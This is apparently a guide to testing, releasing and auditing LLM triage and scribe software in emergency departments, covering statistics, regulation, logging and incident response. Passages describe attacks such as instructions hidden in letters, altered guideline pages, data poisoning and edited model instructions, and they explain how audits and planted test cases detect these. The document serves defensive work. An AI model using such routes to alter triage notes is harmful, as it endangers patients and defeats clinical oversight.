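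A system can be repeatable and still be wrong, as a program that always answered "level 3" would be, so reviewers also need to read the cases it gets wrong. In one urology case, a 58-year-old with diabetes had numbness and swelling around the perineum and a low fever, which can be early signs of a fast-spreading infection. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and advised a clinic visit "today or tomorrow". A reviewer who saw only the score couldn't tell whether the model tends to explain away symptoms in people with diabetes, which would put Patient A at risk too.

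The study tested ordinary web chatbots in Chinese and let them choose between an emergency department, a clinic and home. Its percentages therefore don't apply to a hospital's triage software, but its method does. Cai and colleagues argue that before a system is deployed, regulators should require repeatability tests, tests of resistance to deliberate manipulation, and a systematic analysis of errors.

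### Changed details and missing ones

Suppose staff take 1,000 past records, add one clinically irrelevant line to each, and compare the triage levels before and after. The level becomes less urgent in 30 records, becomes more urgent in 10, and stays the same in 960. The flip rate is 4% (40 of 1,000), and the net downward shift is 2% (30 minus 10, divided by 1,000).

McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the imbalance, using only the 40 records that changed. The test statistic is (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10. If the added line had no consistent effect, each of those records would be as likely to move up as down, like a coin toss, and the exact probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.2%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 0.8% to 3.2%.

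The test still works despite ordinary variation between runs. This variation inflates the flip rate but not the net shift, because two runs of identical text are equally likely to differ in either direction. However, both versions have to go through the same procedure. Comparing the most common of ten answers on the original record with a single answer on the altered one, for example, would be unfair.

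When many details are tested at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 harmless details will look harmful by chance. Albalawi and colleagues compared their set-ups using McNemar's test and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 details, the threshold would be 0.25%, and the example above would only just pass it.

McNemar's test can't detect instability when a model moves as many patients up as down. So the hospital needs a second limit on how many patients the model moves from level 2 to level 3 for no clinical reason, regardless of what happens to other patients.

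To test how the software handles incomplete records, staff delete one item at a time, such as Patient B's oxygen saturation or the time when Patient A's symptoms began. The software should ask for the missing item or at least not lower the level. Published accuracy figures may be of little help in judging this. Albalawi and colleagues excluded 35,900 of 425,087 visits (8%) because vital signs or triage information were missing, but in a working department those patients would still need a level.

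### Attacks by authorised staff

The testers need written permission, a copy of the system, invented patients, and a named person who can halt the test. They try the access points described earlier, for example by hiding an instruction in a letter, altering a guideline in the reference library, or using the scribe's account to enter a false respiratory rate.

The 3/*n* rule does not work for deliberate attacks. If 300 test attacks fail, that puts an upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks, but a real attacker can choose one that nobody tried. The testers should therefore also check that the limits on permissions hold. If the LLM's account can file a triage level, release should stop, however well the model resisted the attacks.

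### Silent running and limited use

Old records are tidier than live ones because, during a real shift, vital signs can arrive late, a recording can cut out, or the software can attach a result to the wrong visit. Wong and Wong recommend silent running as the first step for their Hong Kong system. The software writes a note and suggests a triage level for each arriving patient, but the triage nurse sees neither. In the department with 40,000 visits a year, a month of silent running would cover nearly 500 urgent patients and several weekends.

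The hospital has to decide beforehand what reviewers should do if the hidden level looks right and the nurse's looks wrong. A reviewer who notices that Patient A, still waiting, should be level 2 can't ethically stay silent until the study ends. The hospital could let reviewers read the results only after patients have left, or it could authorize them to alert the charge nurse. Alerts make the comparison slightly less reliable, but they're better for the patients.

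Limited use can show how nurses react to the text, which silent running can't. It might begin with adults only, on weekday shifts when a senior nurse is free to watch. The raise-only rule could apply throughout this period. Nurses should also triage some patients without the system, so that switching it off doesn't cause a crisis.

Albalawi and colleagues propose a two-layer safety framework for live use. In the first layer, the nurse approves, changes or overrides each suggested level. In the second, developers later use those corrections to refine the software. The researchers haven't tested either layer. The first depends on nurses noticing mistakes, and the trials of wrong advice give good reason to doubt that they will. So does the second, because an error that a nurse accepts never becomes a correction, and the developers may count it as a success. Each refinement also changes the system,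 which carries its own risks.

### Who decides

A senior emergency nurse or doctor should decide whether to release the system. That person needs written authority to refuse and a job that doesn't depend on the project launching on time. Neither the vendor nor the manager who bought the system should make the decision. A small department could ask a clinician from a neighbouring hospital to make it. The head of IT security needs a separate veto over the security stage, since a clinician can't easily judge those results. Once the system is live, any triage nurse should be able to switch it off during a shift without asking permission.

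### Which changes need a retest

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version | Everything up to and including silent running |
| Hospital's instructions to the model | Past cases, repeated runs, changed and incomplete records, injected text |
| Reference library | Cases that call up the new or altered pages, a fixed sample of other cases, and a search for hidden instructions |
| Note template | Changed and incomplete records, and a check that each danger sign still reaches the note |

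The small changes are easy to wave through, because nobody thinks of a shorter note template as a new medical system.

Retesting is quicker if the hospital keeps a locked set of perhaps 1,000 past cases. Staff run the old and new versions on the same cases, apply McNemar's test, and read only the cases whose triage level changed. The vendor shouldn't see the set, because it could then tune the software to pass. Staff need to replace some cases each year as the department's patients change.

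All of this depends on the vendor giving notice of a new model version and keeping the old one running until the hospital has finished testing. If the vendor can't promise that, the hospital can't know whether its nurses are using the system it tested, and I would treat that alone as a reason not to release.

 

The one exception is an urgent security fix, which the hospital may have to install before retesting. In that case, the hospital can hide the suggested levels until the retest is done.

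### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The list of these systems, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. Such a system remains high-risk even if a nurse reviews its output, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

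It is less clear whether scribes count as high-risk. The European Commission puts software that transcribes emergency calls outside the triage category, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. By that reasoning, a scribe that only drafts triage notes might also fall outside it, although Patient A's altered note shows how a draft alone can lower someone's priority. But Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as treating a combined system as high-risk if any module has a listed use. On that reading, a scribe sold as part of a product that also suggests triage levels would be high-risk. The draft guidelines aren't binding.

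The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, including protection against data poisoning. The developer must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Neither article sets a maximum miss rate or flip rate, so a hospital has to choose its own.

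These duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool can fall into both groups, so December 2027 is the safer date to plan for.

A system already on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it stays outside them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A large update could bring an old system under the full rules, so the hospital's record of changes has a legal use. A hospital that changes what a tool is for, perhaps by instructing a general chatbot to assign triage levels, may also take on the developer's duties.

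A 2016 US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out how it interprets that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the 2022 version in January. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It can't analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must work with medical information, and it must support a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

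JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. Triage is time-critical, so a hospital should ask any vendor that claims an exemption to justify it in writing. An exemption wouldn't show that the tool is safe, because the nurse may be reviewing reasons that came from an altered note.

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, both with legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Each requires a hazard log, a written safety case, and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. That officer is an obvious choice to hold the power to refuse a release. Both standards also cover later modifications, so a hospital needs to update its safety case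 when it changes the model, the instructions, the library or the template.

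## Audits of a system in use

A system and its patients may change after release, so earlier tests may no longer show how the system behaves. A hospital can't assume that the vendor is watching for these changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

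### What to store for each patient

Suppose Patient A is triaged at level 4 and has a heart attack in the waiting room. If the hospital has kept only the final note, a reviewer can't reconstruct the decision, because nobody can tell whether she said "jaw ache and nausea for several days", the scribe transcribed her incorrectly, or someone changed the text.

| What to store | What a reviewer can establish |
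|---|---|
| The recording or transcript, and any document the software read | Whether Patient A said "40 minutes" |
| The model version and the exact instructions | Whether an update or an edit came before the error |
| Retrieved guideline pages and past cases | Whether the model worked from an altered page |
| The original output, including text that nurses don't normally see | Whether "several days" was already in the draft |
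| Every later edit, with the account that made it | Who changed the draft, and how |
| The nurse's provisional and final levels | Whether the level changed after the nurse read the draft |
| The time of each step and of each measurement | What the nurse could have known at that moment |

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for such records. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and an identifier, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal material such as retrieved documents, the output, the outcome, and any feedback. The software sends the first message to the log when the run starts, so a record exists even if the model fails to answer. The software can write to the log but not read it. A hospital should also make sure the software can't overwrite earlier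 entries.

The researchers tried MedLog on four hospital systems, none of them a triage tool. In an intensive care unit in Bern, it exposed a fault that earlier testing had largely missed. The software there predicts circulatory failure, partly from a blood test for lactate. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model seems to have treated the lack of a recent test as a sign that staff weren't worried. A tool that reassesses waiting patients could make the same mistake with Patient B if nobody measured his breathing for three hours. A reviewer could spot the mistake only if the log showed how old each reading was.

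The software should supply the model's version number, because people get it wrong. *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model* (Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik, 2026) names ChatGPT 5.2 as the model used between August and October 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.2 until that December, so readers can't be sure which model produced the results.

### Privacy and retention

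A full log is a second copy of very sensitive information. It also shows how often each nurse overrules the software, and nurses who expect managers to use that against them have a reason to overrule it less. Noori and colleagues call for protecting logs with the same safeguards as other health records, including role-based access and a record of who opened what.

They also suggest that the log can hold references to the clinical record instead of copies, so that less can leak. But if someone alters Patient A's note, a link in the log leads to the altered version, and an auditor can't tell from the log that it changed. The log therefore needs either a locked copy or a fingerprint, a short code that, like the digital signature described earlier, stops matching if anyone changes a word. A fingerprint takes almost no space and reveals nothing about the patient, but it can't restore the original.

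Recordings are the most intrusive item to keep and the hardest to do without. Noori and colleagues describe keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, then keeping only a sample, and keeping summaries longer than detailed records. A triage department might keep recordings for 90 days and keep text, versions and triage levels for several years, subject to local law. It could keep a recording longer if the patient became critically ill, complained or set off an alert. Data poisoning may take months to notice, and if the recording had been deleted by then, nobody could show that Patient A had mentioned sweating. Keeping a random one in 50 of the remaining recordings for longer would preserve some evidence.

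### Random and outcome-linked audit

The simplest audit is to pull 50 charts at random each month and compare the notes with the recordings. If one visit in 400 is affected, the chance that 50 charts include at least one is 1 − (399/400)⁵⁰, or about 12%. A 95% chance would require about 1,200 charts, which would take two years at that pace.

An outcome-linked audit compares each patient's assigned priority with what later happened to them. Staff review everyone placed at levels 3 to 5 who soon died, entered intensive care or had emergency surgery. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a Brazilian study, has a slightly longer list that a hospital could adopt, covering any of these within 24 hours of leaving the department: intensive care, an emergency operation, cardiac catheterisation, endoscopy, bronchoscopy, transfer to another acute hospital, or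 death. Catheterisation matters for Patient A because it is a common treatment for a heart attack.

The audit workload is manageable. In *Validation of a modified South African triage scale in a high-resource setting*, 0.8% of patients at the three least urgent levels (3 to 5) went straight from the emergency department to intensive care or surgery, and 0.06% died within 24 hours. At those rates, a department with 40,000 visits a year, 34,000 of them at levels 3 to 5, would have about 290 such charts to review each year, or fewer than six a week.

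Suppose 100 of the 40,000 notes are altered, and ten of those patients end up on the list. Reviewing the 290 charts on the list would find all ten, while 290 random charts would on average include fewer than one altered note. But the review would miss the other 90 patients. For example, nobody would review Patient B's chart if he waited three hours, got a nebuliser and went home, even though his care was delayed.

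Wider criteria find some of these patients. The definitions that Sax and colleagues used include urgent drugs, so they pick up a level-3 patient whose low blood sugar staff corrected in time. About 1.1% of visits met their definition of meaningful undertriage, which would be roughly 435 charts a year in the same department. To test the definitions before they were used, pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 random records without knowing the computer's classification, and agreed with it 96% of the time. Most disagreements involved information that is hard to extract from a record, such as pain. A hospital can also start from the final diagnosis, as Sax and colleagues did in their later study of three dangerous conditions, and check how long each patient waited for the key test. This method includes patients who recovered, but only if they had one of the chosen diagnoses.

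Random audits are still necessary because none of the other methods can estimate how often notes are wrong across all patients. Mixing the random charts with the others also helps counter hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows that a patient died will tend to see warning signs throughout the chart, so reviewers should assign a triage level before they learn the outcome.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) explains why having an LLM read every chart can't replace review by clinicians. It cites a test of eight designs in which LLMs were good at spotting added or altered content, but only slightly better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. Such a reviewer might catch "several days" in Patient A's note but miss that the sweating was left out. Checking each fact in the transcript against the note closed part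 of this gap. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the reviewing model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Both results come from preprints by one team, so the exact figures are uncertain. The paper recommends that clinicians also review a random sample of the notes that the model passed, without seeing its verdict.

### How slowly a rise appears

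An outcome-linked audit needs a threshold for deciding when a month's count of undertriaged patients is worrying. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 200 critically ill patients a month and normally undertriages 8% of them. The expected count is 16, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 3.8. A conventional control chart raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the expected value, which here means 28 or more undertriaged patients in a month.

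If a faulty update raised the undertriage rate to 12%, the average count would rise by eight patients a month to 24, which is still inside the limit. The count would cross the limit in only about 22% of months, so the alarm would take four and a half months on average to go off.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects the rise sooner because it carries evidence forward. Each month, staff add the difference between the count and a reference value to a running total, which never goes below zero. A sensible reference value here is 20, halfway between 16 and 24. If the limit is 10 and the faulty update arrives in month 2, the chart might look like this:

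| Month | Undertriaged patients | Count minus 20 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | +6 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | +3 | 11: alarm |

None of these months would set off the conventional chart. The CUSUM chart would take about three months on average to detect the rise, and it would raise a false alarm about once every 40 years, compared with once every 30 years for the conventional chart. Three months is still slow, because by then the update would have led to about 24 extra cases of undertriage.

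Staff can also update the total after every patient. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the usual weights. Each is the logarithm of the result's probability at the bad rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. If the normal undertriage rate is 8% and the bad rate is 12%, an undertriaged patient adds ln(0.12/0.08), or 0.41, and a correctly triaged one subtracts 0.04.

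Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested a CUSUM chart on past births at a Bristol hospital, where the bad outcome was a low score for the newborn's condition. Among first-time mothers, the normal rate of low scores was 0.60%. The chart raised an alarm at the 755th delivery of the year, after seven low scores (0.93%). They calculated that raising the chart's limit from 1 to 1.5 would reduce false alarms from one in 1,730 deliveries to one in 4,420, but detecting a 50% rise in the odds of a low score would take 1,300 deliveries instead of 710.

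Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data first when the alarm goes off. A new code for intensive care admissions could produce the same pattern as a faulty model. Staff can meanwhile chart figures available the same day, such as the share of arrivals at each triage level. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, describes using CUSUM to track shifts in both a model's input data and its results.

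### What totals hide

Neither chart can reveal an alteration aimed at one patient, because one more case in a month is well within ordinary variation. Errors affecting a small group can also be hard to see in the total. If five of the 200 critically ill patients each month have sickle cell disease, and an edited instruction sends all five to level 3, the average monthly count rises from 16 to 20.6. The conventional chart will rarely flag that increase, and the CUSUM total will gain only 0.6 a month on average.

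Separate charts for each group help, but they are erratic when a group has few patients. In Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the gap in the software's accuracy between men and women in 18-day periods. The CUSUM briefly crossed its warning line, probably because some periods contained few patients.

A study from Bordeaux shows that a small overall difference can hide many changes in individual triage levels. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM on half of 144,888 past visits to imitate the triage levels nurses had assigned. They then used a second model to swap the patient's sex in the records of the other half, and compared the predicted levels for the original and swapped versions of each record.

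The model gave the man's and woman's versions different urgency levels in 8.4% of the 72,444 pairs. The woman's version was rated less urgent in about 4.8% of pairs and the man's in about 3.7%, a net shift against women of 1.1 points. The average difference was about a hundredth of a level. On records from Boston, the levels differed in 28.2% of pairs, with a net shift of 2.2 points. Retraining the model on Boston records without any mention of sex removed the gap between men's and women's average levels, and agreement with the recorded levels didn't fall.

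Guerra-Adames and colleagues measured how the words in records change the output of a model trained on records, and never observed a nurse with a patient. They call their results hypothesis-generating and the method "not yet an operational fairness audit". For it to become one, clinicians who don't know the patient's sex would have to triage the same notes again, and the notes would ideally be linked to what happened to the patients.

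Halıcı and colleagues audited ChatGPT by patient group in Kütahya, Turkey. They gave it the local triage rules and the details of 1,960 adult visits, and compared the triage levels it assigned with those assigned by staff. By their count, ChatGPT placed an urgent patient in a non-urgent category in 5.4% of visits by people under 45 and 18.1% of visits by people aged 65 or over. The figure was 19.3% for people with diabetes, 22.0% for injuries and 4.1% for infections.

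The result for diabetes is worrying for Patient A, but the difference by age may have arisen mostly because many more of the older patients were urgent, so more of them could be placed too low. Among urgent patients, the model recognised 63.5% of the oldest group and 58.7% of the youngest as urgent.

Some of the study's figures also conflict. The abstract gives 71.3% exact agreement, but the full grid of results gives 64.6%. In that grid, staff rated 460 patients urgent, and the model put 170 of them (37%) in a non-urgent category. The text gives 431 urgent patients, but that is the number the model rated urgent. Halıcı and colleagues caution that the level staff assigned was a practical comparison, not proof of the right answer. They also note that they ran no formal test of whether the groups differed, and they want studies with patient outcomes before anyone uses such a system. A hospital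 could use the same breakdown by age, illness and complaint in its own audit, but shouldn't rely on the study's percentages.

### Checks on the text itself

Finding an alteration aimed at one person requires checks that look at individual records or at the system's parts.

| Check | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the logged output with the patient's record | Text or a level that someone changed after the model produced it | Anything that changed before the model ran |
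| Compare the instructions and library with approved copies | An edited instruction or guideline page | A fault in the model |
| Replay stored inputs | An output that the logged model and instructions don't reproduce | A poisoned model, which makes the same mistake again |
| Run planted test cases | A change in how the system treats patients like the planted ones | An alteration aimed at somebody unlike them |

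A computer can make the first comparison for every patient within seconds of filing. Nurses will often correct the draft for good reasons, so the warning sign is a difference that no recorded edit explains. This check is the best protection for a single targeted patient, provided that no one who can alter the record can also alter the log.

Replay means running the stored input again with the same model version, instructions and retrieved pages. A single mismatch proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same input. At the University of California, San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged an LLM that answers questions about sepsis care from patients' notes. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% on whether the notes described an infection, which takes more interpretation. When Halıcı and colleagues reran 500 visits with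 identical input, 3.2% switched between urgent and non-urgent.

Staff should therefore rerun a suspicious case many times. If none of 20 reruns gives Patient A level 4, ordinary variation is an unlikely explanation, unless the model gives that level in fewer than about 14% of runs. Reruns can't help if the stored input is wrong, because a model that receives "several days" again will probably give the same answer. Staff also have to compare the input with the recording.

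Planted test cases are invented patients with known triage levels. The hospital might run 20 through the live software every night, including versions of Patients A and B and a patient from each group that an attacker or a faulty update might affect. If an edited instruction lowered the priority of everyone with diabetes, a test case with diabetes could reveal it the next morning. The LLM must not be able to distinguish the test cases from real patients, so the label that keeps them out of the waiting list has to be hidden from it. Staff should also vary the wording so that nobody can write an instruction that leaves the test cases unaffected. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that fixed cases can't show whether a system still works on the current mix of patients, so clinicians need to review new cases too.

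A hospital can test its auditors in the same way. If staff delete one important fact from each of 20 copies of old notes and reviewers catch 12 of the deletions, the reviewers are probably missing a good share of real omissions too.

### Responding to a suspected alteration

A single wrong line is usually a drafting error. The hospital should suspect an alteration if the record differs from the log without a recorded edit, a digital signature or planted test case fails, or several notes are wrong in the same direction. The proposed order of steps below puts patients before the investigation because finding the cause may take days.

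1. Protect the people who are waiting. A nurse goes to each of them, asks what is wrong and when it started, and repeats the vital signs, beginning with levels 3 to 5. At two minutes each, 30 patients would take one nurse an hour, so this needs extra staff. Patient A gets an electrocardiogram.

2. Return to manual triage. Staff switch off the drafts and suggested levels and hide those already on screen. The minimum-priority rule and the early electrocardiogram rule stay on, because neither depends on the LLM. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off an automated check can remove a safeguard, and advise verifying the fallback before release. For a triage desk, that means nurses should have practised working without the software.

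3. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone restarts the software or installs a fix, IT staff copy the logs, recordings, instructions and library, and suspend automatic deletion. Nobody who had permission to edit those files should do this alone.

4. Find the other patients affected. Staff search the log back to the last time the relevant planted cases passed, and include people who have gone home. Someone whose chest pain became "indigestion" in the note may need a phone call that evening. In a department with 40,000 visits a year, nightly planted cases would leave about 110 visits to check, and monthly ones more than 3,300.

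5. Locate the cause. Investigators work backwards from the record to the model's output, the retrieved pages, the instructions, the input and the recording, until they find where the text first went wrong. Only then can they judge whether it was an accident.

6. Report it. The hospital tells the affected patients, its clinical safety and IT security leads, and any regulator that the law requires. It should tell the vendor on the first day, without waiting for step 5, because other hospitals may be running the same model version.

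7. Retest before switching the system back on, as after any other change. The senior clinician who approved the original release decides whether it returns. Patient A's case joins the planted cases, so that staff will find out overnight if the same fault comes back.
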